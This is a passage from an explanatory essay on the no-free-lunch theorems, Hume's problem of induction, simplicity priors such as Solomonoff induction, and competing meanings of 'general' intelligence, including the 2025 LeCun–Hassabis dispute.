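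Their main case compares Wolpert's two scientists, one who uses cross-validation and one who uses its opposite, anti-cross-validation. In a simplified version, each scientist has *n* examples and *m* algorithms, trains every algorithm on half of the examples and tests it on the other half. The first scientist keeps the algorithm that performs best on the test, and its expected error is at most √(ln *m* / *n*) above that of the best algorithm on the list. With 1,000 examples, this margin is less than 7 percentage points for 100 algorithms and less than 12 for a million. By the same reasoning, the second scientist, who keeps the worst performer, ends up close to the worst algorithm on the list.

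Both scientists choose from the same trained candidates, so the first cannot do worse than the second by more than this margin on any problem, though she may do better by far more. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say they cannot imagine a condition that would give an interesting guarantee for the second scientist.

The guarantee assumes that all the examples come independently from one unchanging source, and it counts errors on inputs already seen as well as new ones. Wolpert objects that such results do not by themselves carry over to unseen inputs alone, however many there are. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that in practice the error rate on all inputs is often close to the rate on unseen ones.

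Both can be right. Suppose there are far more possible inputs than examples, and every input is equally likely to come up. The seen inputs then hardly affect the score, and the first scientist's worst possible deficit on unseen cases is also small. Her uniform average still equals her rival's, because he loses to her by a lot on some problems but beats her by a little on many more. Wolpert calls such asymmetries "head-to-head" distinctions, and has speculated that they might one day explain why cross-validation is the better policy.

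This does not justify the model. The scientist may have good reasons for her list of algorithms, but they come from earlier inductions from experience, which rest on assumptions of their own. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this leads back to Hume's problem of induction. They take some comfort from the philosopher Elliott Sober's argument that Hume was wrong to look for a single principle behind all induction. Every induction needs some assumption, but they need not all share the same one, and a scientist can examine hers one at a time. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also admit that deep learning fits their account less well, because it is hard to separate the model from the method in a large neural network.

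### Following whatever has worked

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz thinks Hume's problem can be solved. *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* (Schurz, 2016) describes the theorem as a "radicalized version of Hume's induction skepticism". Schurz's answer to it is **meta-induction**, the policy of following whichever prediction methods have succeeded so far.

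Copying the current leader is the simplest way to do this, but it is not always the best. Two weather forecasters might always disagree, with whichever one is ahead being wrong the next day. A follower who also picks the wrong one whenever they are tied would then be wrong every day, while each forecaster is right about half the time. Schurz's preferred version predicts a weighted average of the forecasts, with weights that depend on past success. With these two forecasters, it would settle close to even odds, and in the long run its average daily error would be no larger than either forecaster's.

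In every possible sequence of events, weighted meta-induction does at least as well in the long run as the best method it has access to, though it may fall slightly behind in the short run. The proof of this theorem uses no prior. *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz, 2024) uses the theorem to justify induction in two steps. First, meta-induction is the best available policy whatever the world is like. Second, inductive methods have the better record so far, so following meta-induction means continuing to use them. The paper defends this argument against a challenge from Sterkenburg.

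Wolpert accepts that policies of this kind keep a predictor's regret (how far it falls short of the best available method) low. He denies that this solves Hume's problem, because his own theorem still implies that every way of combining forecasts is right half the time when averaged over all sequences. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* he argues that low regret is a head-to-head advantage, which conventional Bayesian decision theory does not count as a reason to prefer one method to another. He adds that the guarantees are weak for actual science, because researchers compare only a few theories at a time and do not switch between them after every observation.

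Schurz explains how both theorems can be true. There are uncountably many infinite sequences in which meta-induction does strictly better than some inferior method, but the uniform prior gives all of them together a probability of zero, so they don't affect Wolpert's average. He argues that these sequences are the only worlds in which an intelligent prediction method has any chance, and he sees no reason to exclude them from the start.

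Wolpert also constructs weights on problems under which anti-cross-validation beats a coin toss while cross-validation does worse than one. He takes this to refute the claim that meta-induction succeeds wherever any method does. Schurz grants the construction but points out that it doesn't let the meta-inductivist see the rival method's predictions. If she could see them, she would come to match the rival's success wherever it is the best method available. Schurz's guarantee is therefore relative to a list of methods, much like the guarantee for cross-validation, so a person with only bad methods to follow will predict badly.

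In his dispute with Schurz, Wolpert tries to support equal weights from experience. He notes that statistical physics assigns equal probability to all the detailed states of an isolated system, and that thousands of experiments confirm this. He was arguing against a different prior, uniform over frequencies, which he thought Schurz held. Schurz replies that he doesn't hold that view, and that Wolpert has confused physical chances with the beliefs a person should have before any evidence. Even if Wolpert were right, the physics would not help the case against general AI. As he says himself, equal weights on the detailed states make the large-scale behaviour of matter so regular. A learner can discover that regularity. Physicists' confidence in those weights also comes from induction.

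### The sceptic's rejoinder

Most people would reject the uniform average because the world has been orderly so far, but this assumes that the future will resemble the past. Hume argued that using past experience to justify that assumption is circular. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* Wolpert imagines different universes that have produced exactly the same scientific data up to now. Scientists could not use the data to determine which of these universes they live in.

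By the no-free-lunch theorem, if every sequence counts equally, those on which an inductive rule does well cannot outweigh those on which it does badly. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) uses this result to argue against the philosopher Roger White, who proposed in 2015 that far more sequences are friendly to induction than unfriendly, which would make inductive methods reliable before any evidence comes in.

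The rejoinder is right that past regularity cannot provide a non-circular reason to reject the uniform prior, but that is no reason to accept the prior. A sceptic who suspends judgement about every weighting cannot claim that all learners will do equally well in the actual world, because that claim also depends on a weighting. She can say only that nobody has proved otherwise. This is much too weak to support the argument against general AI, which makes a claim about what machines will be unable to do.

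The sceptic's objection applies to people as much as to machines. A doctor who expects a drug to work because it worked in trials has no better answer to it than a computer program that makes the same prediction from the same trials. If lacking an answer meant that the program wasn't intelligent, it would mean that the doctor wasn't either.

Anyone who believed that we can learn nothing from experience would also have to give up most of the other arguments against the danger. For example, Chollet observed that no human brain has yet designed an intelligence greater than itself. Under the uniform prior, neither that record nor the limits of past AI systems is evidence about what the next brain or system can do.

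## Simplicity as a bias that works across structured problems

A learner that rejects the uniform average still has to choose a bias to replace it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that both main schools of statistics need a bias. Bayesians state theirs at the start as a prior, while frequentists introduce theirs along the way by choosing which hypotheses to test and in what order.

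One bias can help with very different problems if they have something in common. The theorems therefore don't imply that each kind of problem needs its own bias, though people often read them that way. Suppose that handwritten letters, the movements of planets and a bakery's loaves all follow rules that are much shorter than a list of the observations they cover. A learner that prefers short rules then has an advantage on all three, even if it starts with no knowledge of any of them. Philosophers call this preference for simple explanations Occam's razor.

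### How few strings are simple

The **Kolmogorov complexity** of an object is the length, in bits (0s and 1s), of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares two thousand-digit numbers. If every digit is a 9, a one-line program can print the number by repeating an instruction. If the digits are random, the program has to contain the number itself, so it is about as long as the number.

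Most strings, like the random number, have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs of at most *n* − 21 bits, and each program produces at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, has a description more than 20 bits shorter than itself. This holds for any string length and any universal computer.

A yes-or-no labelling of a million inputs is a string of a million bits. Fewer than one in a million such labellings can be compressed by even 20 bits, about the space of three typed characters. A uniform average over all labellings is therefore almost entirely an average over noise. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, consider such patternless problems no more interesting than predicting coin tosses.

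Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use the count to prove a no-free-lunch theorem. A classifier can beat chance on random labels only to the extent that its program is long enough to store some of them. For example, with high probability, no classifier with a 10,000-bit program can shorten a list of a million random yes-or-no labels by more than about one per cent.

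They also tested whether real data look like noise by compressing them with an ordinary program. A collection of Amazon reviews shrank to 393.2 megabytes and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes, including the software to unpack them. If every possible file of the original size were equally likely, the chance of the reviews shrinking that far would be less than one in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion. Part of the reduction could have come from wasteful file formats, so they shuffled the data at random and compressed them again. The shuffled files shrank only to 836.7 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes, so much of the reduction for the reviews, and some of it for the speech, came from the order of the data.

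### Four ways to predict a coin

In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky ranks four ways of predicting a sequence of coin tosses, from the least general to the most.

1. A fixed rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It is the best possible rule for a coin with exactly that bias.
2. Laplace's rule of succession starts without knowing the bias and learns it from the tosses.
3. A person can also notice that a sequence runs HTTHTTHTT, where Laplace's rule would only settle on a probability of one third for heads.
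4. Solomonoff induction can learn any pattern that a short program can generate.

Laplace's rule comes from averaging over all the biases the coin might have. This gives a particular sequence of *s* heads and *f* tails a probability of *s*! *f*!/(*s* + *f* + 1)!, where *s*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *s*. The probability is 1/1,001 for 1,000 heads in a row and 1/1,002 for 1,001. Dividing the second by the first gives the forecast of 1,001/1,002 mentioned earlier.

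Yudkowsky doesn't score the predictors, but a standard penalty makes the comparison exact. The penalty is one bit if a predictor gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, three for 1/8, and so on. Always answering 50-50 therefore gives a penalty of one bit per toss. A person has no formula, so the last row of the table uses a simple stand-in. It starts with 90 per cent of its probability on Laplace's rule and divides the other 10 per cent equally among the 62 possible blocks of one to five tosses, each repeated for ever.

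| Penalty in bits over 1,000 tosses | 500 heads, no pattern | 730 heads, no pattern | HTT repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50-50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always 0.73 for heads | 1,172 | 841 | 1,410 |
| Laplace's rule | 1,005 | 846 | 924 |
| Laplace's rule plus repeating blocks | 1,005 | 846 | 9 |

On the coin that suits it, the fixed rule saves 159 bits compared with 50-50. Laplace's rule saves 154 without being given the bias, and can do the same for a coin with any other bias. The most it can lose to 50-50 over 1,000 tosses, whatever the sequence, is about 5 bits, which happens when heads and tails are evenly balanced. Also checking for 62 repeating blocks adds only 0.15 bits to the loss when none of them appears, because the predictor loses only the tenth of its probability set aside for them. When one does appear, the penalty falls from 924 bits to 9.

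Yudkowsky argues that giving up the uniform prior does little harm on random tosses. This is true of the three predictors that learn, but the fixed rule loses another 0.17 bits with every toss of a fair coin.

The no-free-lunch theorem still holds for plain guesses of heads or tails, but a predictor that prepares for patterns that may never appear incurs only a small penalty in bits.

### Solomonoff induction

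The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff extended this idea in the 1960s to every pattern that a program can generate. His method, **Solomonoff induction**, predicts from a prior that gives more weight to sequences produced by shorter programs. The prior probability of a string *x* is

M(*x*) = the sum of 2^(−length of *p*) over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*.

The sum leaves out copies of a program with useless bits added at the end, so that no program is counted twice. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 to the sum, and a 20-bit program contributes about one millionth. To predict the next bit, the method divides the probability of the string with that bit added by the probability of the string so far.

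M(*x*) is also the probability that a universal computer will print output beginning with *x* if each bit of its program is chosen by a coin toss. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a justification of Occam's razor, because the method treats all programs of the same length alike yet still favours simple outputs. However, someone who treats all *outputs* alike gets the uniform prior and learns nothing. Indifference alone therefore doesn't settle which prior to use, because the result depends on what one is indifferent about.

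The main guarantee applies to any sequence that a program can generate. At each step, the method assigns some probability to outcomes other than the one that occurs. Over the whole infinite sequence, these probabilities add up to at most *K* × ln 2, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence and ln 2 is about 0.69. If that program has 100 bits, the total is at most 69.3, so the method can give the true next bit a probability below one half at most 138 times.

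Laplace's rule has no such limit. If every loaf nourishes, its shortfalls are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without bound. After 1,000 good loaves, it gives only about a one-half chance that the next 1,000 will all be good, and it always assigns zero probability to the claim that every loaf in an endless series will nourish. Solomonoff induction gives that claim a fair share of the probability from the start, because the claim has a very short program, and it approaches certainty as good loaves accumulate.

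The guarantee holds only if some program can generate the sequence, or calculate the probabilities of the random process behind it, and if the method receives the right answer after each prediction. In the random case, the bound applies to the squared differences between the method's probabilities and the true ones. The bound limits only the total shortfall, so a long simple stretch could still give way to something complicated.

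A second bound accounts for what the method has already seen. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a detailed picture, about a million bits long even after compression, that repeats without end. The first bound allows hundreds of thousands of errors. But once the method has seen the picture, the instruction to copy it is enough to describe the rest of the sequence, so the second bound allows very few further errors.

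Solomonoff induction also loses little on random data. Apart from a fixed constant, its expected penalty exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most the length of that predictor's program. A program that always answers 50-50 is very short, so on a fair coin the method's expected penalty can be only slightly higher than that program's.

### A free lunch in classification

In the classification problems of the no-free-lunch theorems, the learner gets no feedback after training. Lattimore and Hutter showed that under a simplicity prior, some learners perform better on average than others here too. If the Solomonoff prior sets the probability of each labelling, and the training data include all but a fixed number of the labels, then some learner has an average error below one half once the total number of inputs is large enough.

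Their proof works as follows for a customer who has tried all but six of a bakery's many kinds of loaf.

1. If every kind she has tried nourishes, she predicts that the other six will too. If not, she predicts all yes or all no for the rest, whichever has the lower expected error. That error is at most one half.
2. The labelling on which every kind nourishes has a short program, however many kinds there are. Its probability therefore stays above some fixed value as the bakery's range grows.
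3. Only 63 other labellings agree with an unbroken run of good loaves. Each has to specify which kinds are the exceptions, and the probability of each shrinks towards zero as the range grows.
4. For a large enough range, what she gains on the first labelling outweighs what she can lose on the other 63.

Lattimore and Hutter themselves call this result "extremely weak", because the advantage over chance may be tiny. Their second theorem, which is more useful, concerns a learner that always picks the simplest labelling consistent with its training data. If the training data are a small part of a large and easily described set of inputs, the learner's error on the rest is at most about twice the complexity of the true labelling, in bits, divided by the number of training examples. With 100,000 examples and a true labelling of 1,000 bits, this limit is 2 per cent. Constants that depend on the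 choice of computer, which Lattimore and Hutter estimate at 100 to 500 bits each, could add about one percentage point.

This second theorem applies to each labelling separately, so it needs no assumption about how probable the labellings are. It gives no guarantee for patternless labels, because their complexity is so high that the bound exceeds 100 per cent.

The training examples must also be well spread. Suppose that only the eight dark loaves among the bakery's 16 kinds nourish. A customer who has tried only the dark kinds will probably find that "all loaves nourish" is the simplest rule that fits, and will be wrong about every pale loaf. If she had chosen her loaves by tossing a coin, she would very likely have found the right rule. With only 16 kinds, the choice of computer could still upset the result, but Lattimore and Hutter expect this problem to disappear above about 1,000. The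 theorem also assumes that each input always has the same label.

### Whether neural networks prefer simple data

These guarantees apply to ideal learners. Goldblum and colleagues looked for a similar preference in neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. Their experiments, first published in 2023, used models that are now several generations old.

Convolutional networks are designed for images and assume that neighbouring pixels are related. In one experiment, researchers trained small convolutional networks on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turning each row into a picture by making every column a pixel. The positions of the pixels meant nothing, yet the networks still learned to classify the rows. The researchers then compressed the trained networks and used their compressed size to calculate a guaranteed upper limit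 on their error on new data. This limit was low enough to account for most of the networks' success, so simplicity could explain that much even though the networks were not designed for tables.

A second experiment used GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The researchers generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the complexity rose, much as it does under Solomonoff's prior. The largest version of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more than the smallest did.

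The third experiment tested whether the preference for simplicity exists before training. The researchers generated 100,000 sequences of 100 bits each from versions of the earlier model GPT-2, and measured the length of the block that each sequence repeats. The average length was 98.36 for random sequences, about 98.00 for sequences from untrained models, and between 46.34 and 60.81 for those from trained models. With so many samples, chance cannot explain the difference between the untrained models and random sequences, but the difference is very small. Nearly all of the preference in this test came from training on human text, which is highly structured.

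Goldblum and colleagues also combined two image classifiers into a single model, with a penalty for relying on the larger classifier. The smaller, GoogLeNet, does well with little training data, and the larger, ViT, does well with a lot.

| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 (small dataset) | CIFAR-100 (small dataset) | ImageNet (large dataset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
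| Both, with a preference for GoogLeNet | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination matched the better classifier on two datasets and came within about three percentage points of it on the third. All three datasets consist of photographs, so the result shows that one learner can handle different amounts of data, but not that it can handle different subjects.

Later work has mostly supported the finding that neural networks favour simplicity, but disputes what it explains. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of Goldblum's co-authors, restated the case in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), which recommends building general-purpose learners by combining a very flexible model with a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity. More independent support comes from *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026). According to the paper, the standard technique of keeping a network's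 weights (the numbers that training adjusts) small already amounts to a very strong prior for simple programs.

Researchers disagree about how closely the networks resemble Solomonoff's ideal. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) and *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) take opposite sides in their titles. In 2025 Mingard and colleagues suggested that networks generalise well because their bias towards simplicity matches the simplicity of structured data. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) replies that linking this bias to Solomonoff's prior adds little. The networks favour one particular kind of simplicity, and a full explanation has to do more than identify it.

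### The choice of computer

A string that is simple on one universal computer may be complicated on another. If a 1,000-bit program lets the first computer run everything written for the second, then the shortest program for any string is at most 1,000 bits longer on the first than on the second. That difference hardly matters for a billion-bit file, but for a short record it can determine which prediction is simplest. Someone could design a computer with a very short command for "the first ten loaves nourish and the rest do not". A customer who had eaten ten good loaves and preferred the shortest program on that computer might well expect the eleventh to be bad.

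Rathmanner and Hutter reply that such a computer is unnatural, because its design contains the very string it makes simple. They propose calling a computer natural if a short program on an agreed reference machine can translate its programs. They admit that there is no agreed reference machine, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. They also point out that the choice matters much less for a learner with a long history. If that history included all of existing science, an unnatural computer could seldom change the learner's next prediction.

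This second reply preserves the guarantees up to a constant, but it does not make the bias neutral. Lattimore and Hutter call the bias universal because it favours no type of structured problem over another. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) objects that the word "simplicity" hides a substantive assumption about which models are good, and that the choice of language is part of that assumption. The objection is sound, but it adds little to the case against general AI, because a learner with a substantive bias can still do well on a wide range of problems if they all fit the bias.

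### An ideal that nobody can compute

Solomonoff induction is not computable, because no program can correctly determine for every program whether it runs forever. A computer can produce increasingly accurate estimates of M(*x*) from below, but it can never calculate how close they are.

Rathmanner and Hutter accept this and treat Solomonoff induction as a "gold standard". They compare it to perfect chess, which requires searching every possible continuation to the end of the game. No machine will ever do that, but programs that search a small fraction of the continuations play very well. Solomonoff induction also has workable approximations. One approximation counts a program's running time as well as its length, which rules out programs that run forever. Ordinary file compressors are another. Researchers have used them to measure how similar two objects are by how much one helps to compress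 the other. With this single measure, they reconstructed the evolutionary tree of 24 mammals from their DNA, drew a family tree of more than 50 languages, and sorted pieces of music by composer.

The approximations do not have the full guarantee. *Solomonoff induction* points out that any actual predictor must use some computable measure of description length, so the diagonal construction produces a sequence on which it fails. Goldblum and colleagues describe a more practical limit in transformers, the design behind GPT-3 and most later language models. A transformer does a bounded amount of computation for each input, which rules out many short algorithms that need more steps, so it can fail on a problem that is simple in Kolmogorov's sense. Solomonoff's theorem therefore does not establish how well real systems learn, which has to be tested.

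### Whether the world is simple

No theorem shows that the problems people face have short descriptions. Goldblum and colleagues say that facts about real data "cannot be proven mathematically", and that their results may not hold for every dataset. Their datasets are also a selected sample, since people tend to collect data where they hope to find a pattern.

Physics offers one reason to expect simplicity. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) reports a 2017 suggestion that neural networks generalise because the problems that interest us usually have simple polynomial Hamiltonians. A Hamiltonian is the formula for a physical system's energy, which determines how the system changes. If so, the simplicity of many everyday problems would follow from the laws of nature. But people learned those laws by induction, so this argument cannot solve Hume's problem of induction.

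Real problems can also be easier than the theorems assume because some inputs are much more common than others. The worst-case theorem for classification relies on all inputs being equally likely. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) shows that the amount of training data a learner needs depends on how evenly the inputs are spread, and can be far smaller than the number of possible inputs. If a bakery lists 10,000 kinds of loaf but nearly all its sales are of five kinds, a customer can learn what she needs from a few dozen loaves. The paper also proves a no-free-lunch theorem for uneven inputs, so this advantage has limits.

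A bias towards simplicity can help even when the world is not simple throughout. Lattimore and Hutter's second theorem implies that a learner that prefers simple labellings can do well on a fairly complicated problem if it has enough data, even if other problems in the same world are pure noise.

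## What "general" means in general intelligence

A learner that prefers simple explanations can do well on many unrelated problems and still fail on most mathematically possible problems. Whether it counts as a general intelligence depends on what "general" means. Step 2 of the argument against dangerous AI assumes a strict meaning, under which a general intelligence must outperform other learners over all possible problems.

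Writers on AI often use "general" to mean only "not narrow". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who says narrow AI performs "particular functions" that used to need human intelligence. It also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose examples of narrow ability are a bat's sonar, a calculator's arithmetic and a chess program's play. An AI could be general in this sense in several ways, and the no-free-lunch theorems rule out only the most demanding one.

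| Meaning of "general" | Do the theorems exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Best on every problem | Yes |
| Successful in every computable environment | Yes, for any agent that a computer can run |
| Successful on average over computable environments, with more weight on simple ones | No |
| Able to run any program | No |
| Able to learn whatever people can learn | No |
| Having abilities that rise and fall together | No |

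### Better than every rival

If all problems have equal weight, all learners have the same average performance. Whatever the weights, no learner is best on every problem, because each does badly on some problem that another learner solves.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, comes close to this strict meaning. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, and concludes that people are not general. He thinks no unaided person could learn, for example, to work out a password from the sound of typing or to tell from an image of a retina whether the person smokes, though narrow AI systems could already do both.

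Yampolskiy also suggests that an AI could escape the theorems by holding many algorithms and choosing among them, but the theorems still apply because the rule for choosing is part of the learner. Wolpert's scientist, who chooses among algorithms by cross-validation, performs the same as any other learner when performance is averaged uniformly over all problems.

### Success across computable environments

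*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind. The paper is the source of the term that Demis Hassabis used against Yann LeCun.

To make the definition exact, they let an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent wins them if it guesses the number of heads. With fair coins it should always guess one, but a good agent will notice if the coins are biased and change its guess. The agent's score in an environment is its expected total reward, which cannot exceed 1. Its universal intelligence is

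the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−*K*) × the agent's score,

where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, as in Solomonoff's prior.

Legg and Hutter test the formula on a series of agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that records which action earned the most reward after each observation does better, but it cannot learn to alternate between two actions because it doesn't record its last move. An agent with a longer memory can learn this, but it may still sit at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward each round, when it could climb for no reward and then slide down for sixteen times as much. It has to look two rounds ahead to discover this.

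IBM's chess computer Deep Blue ranks below the simplest of these learners, because it cannot exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add less than one part in 10³⁰¹ to Deep Blue's score.

Some critics had objected that the no-free-lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply, because they do not use a uniform distribution over environments. With infinitely many environments, they could not have used one anyway.

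Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence does not require success in every situation. They imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. He hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no. After twelve rounds, any intelligent player will be saying yes, but a yes in the thirteenth round gets the player shot. A player who failed to see the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because it was the most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

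They knew of no theorem that limits how high a computable agent can score. The diagonal construction does show that no such agent can succeed in every environment, since an environment can reward only correct predictions and use a copy of the agent to make each of its predictions wrong. But an agent that does well in all the simple environments can fail this way only in a complicated one, which counts little toward its score.

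The measure also cannot be computed, and neither can AIXI, Hutter's name for the agent with the highest possible score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that this makes it hard to build a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, on which the weights depend.

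A further problem, more important to the debate about danger, is that Legg and Hutter's measure gives almost no weight to any single complicated environment, including the one people live in. Legg and Hutter suspect that people, whose brains are "quite specialised" for handling information from the human senses, might score no higher than some machine learning algorithms. A low score would not make people any less able to run a laboratory or an army.

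### What people can learn

In his 2019 paper, which Yampolskiy quotes at length, Chollet describes generality as a matter of degree. *Local generalisation*, or robustness, is the ability to handle new cases of a known task. *Broad generalisation*, or flexibility, is the ability to handle surprises across a wide category of related tasks. One test of this might be Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's proposal to send a robot into an unfamiliar kitchen to make coffee. *Extreme generalisation* covers all the tasks and domains "that fit within the human experience". Chollet calls this last degree "generality", but adds that it is general only in a limited sense, because he defines it by reference to people.

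Beyond this, Chollet places *universality*, which would extend to any task that someone could practically tackle in our universe. The no-free-lunch theorems cover a still wider range, "any task at all". Chollet therefore distinguishes human tasks from feasible tasks, and feasible tasks from all mathematically possible tasks, while step 2 of the argument makes neither distinction.

Chollet lists several things that people do badly, such as planning more than a few years ahead, multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads and thinking in four dimensions. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map. But when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than one of the simplest rules, which is to always go to the farthest point next.

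LeCun gives a more drastic example, which Yampolskiy also quotes. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut them in infancy and reconnected them in a random order, which then stayed fixed. LeCun says the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. The scrambled signal contains the same information, so only the brain's inductive bias would cause the problem. Scrambled orders also vastly outnumber natural ones, since the number of ways to arrange a million fibres has more than five million digits.

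LeCun's example is a thought experiment, and a mismatched bias does not always prevent learning. Goldblum and colleagues trained image networks on tabular data, and the networks learned despite the mismatch. But LeCun claims only that sight would be worse, which is plausible. People have strong biases, and their competence depends on a world that fits those biases.

A learner can have these limits and still learn a great deal. Anyone who defines generality as the range of tasks humans can learn has to accept that this range is limited. The theorems don't rule out a machine that covers the same range, because its designers need not care how well it handles scrambled visual input or random labels.

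### Abilities that rise and fall together

Scott Alexander defends a looser meaning in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He compares intelligence to strength. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping things and so on. One word can stand for all these claims because they tend to be true together. The word is less useful for comparing Tyson with Arnold Schwarzenegger, who might lift more but box worse.

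Alexander argues that mental abilities correlate about as strongly as physical ones. Scores on the verbal and math halves of the SAT, an American university entrance test, have a correlation of 0.72, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and the grip strengths of a person's two hands have a correlation of 0.76. He also notes that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 on both halves of the SAT, and that people do better than chimpanzees on both.

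Chollet claimed in 2017 that intelligence makes sense only with respect to a specific problem. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, a learner's total performance over every possible labelling is fixed, so a gain on some problems must come with a loss on others. A reasonable answer to Chollet is that a learner can still improve at both algebra and reading comprehension if it loses only on patternless problems that nobody sets.

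The argument is weakest when it moves from people to machines. People share a body plan and mostly go to school, so a good score on one test is evidence of ability elsewhere. Legg and Hutter warn that a computer could get a respectable IQ score using algorithms written for typical IQ questions and be next to useless at anything else. Alexander's examples from the GPT series show that abilities have risen together in one family of machines, but not that this must happen in every other kind, and Deep Blue is an obvious exception. Alexander thinks the correlations make the idea of an intelligence explosion coherent, but says they do not show it will happen.

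### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

These meanings led to a public dispute in December 2025. On the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*, LeCun said that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said, according to The Decoder. He cited chess as evidence, saying that people play it badly compared with machines because they lack the memory and speed to explore the tree of possible moves.

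Hassabis replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". He distinguished general from universal intelligence and granted that finite systems must specialise to some degree. But he argued that a general system's architecture can, in theory, learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and that brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and a universal one can run any program. On chess, Hassabis found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

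His distinction between general and universal intelligence is sound, and it is missing from step 2 of the argument. His appeal to Turing machines is weaker. An office laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but it cannot work out from ten loaves whether the eleventh will nourish unless somebody gives it a program for that. Learning means finding a suitable program, or something equivalent, from the data, and being able to run that program does not help to find it.

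Hassabis's claim, as he worded it, is false however much time, memory and data a system has, because the diagonal construction shows that no single program can learn to predict every computable sequence. The claim is true only of sequences that can be computed within a fixed limit on resources. Even then, the standard method is to try candidate programs one by one, and there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits, so the result has little bearing on brains or actual AI systems.

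The two halves of Hassabis's reply are also in some tension. He distinguished general from universal intelligence, but then supported the generality of brains by saying that their architecture can learn anything computable, which is close to universal. The invention of chess and the 747 is better evidence for him, because it shows that people have mastered problems far from any their ancestors faced, and it doesn't imply that they could master every problem.

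LeCun's evidence has a similar gap. Machines beat people at chess, so people are not the best at everything, but we can't infer from this how many things people can learn to do well enough.

### A tiny fraction of all problems

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied to Hassabis in February 2026. They deny confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, because they think people have neither universal intelligence nor the ability to adapt to any computable task. They write that it is "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately Turing machines. Even if brains are, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only an "infinitesimal fraction" of possible functions. They argue that people think of their own intelligence as general because they cannot perceive their blind spots.

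This is a fair reply to the claim about Turing machines. But the fraction is a poor measure of how general anyone is, because it counts every function equally and so brings back the uniform average. Any learner that has to label 1,000 unseen cases yes or no will get at least 900 right on fewer than one in 10¹⁶¹ of the possible labellings. That fraction is the same for a person, for Deep Blue, for a rule that reverses every pattern it finds, and for any machine that Goldfeder and colleagues hope to build. It also amounts to more than 10¹³⁹ labellings, so "few" as a proportion can still be a very large number.

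Despite using the word "infinitesimal", they describe people as "capable of accomplishing or quickly learning a wide range of incredible things" and call the abilities of an average educated adult "truly remarkable". Their argument against human generality doesn't contradict this, so anyone worried about a machine with the same wide range of abilities can accept everything they say about blind spots.

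### The case against definitions of AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues also object to other researchers' definitions of AGI. They sort these definitions by whether the AI must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether those tasks include everything, everything important, everything people can do, or only the important things people can do. They say a good definition has to be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess.

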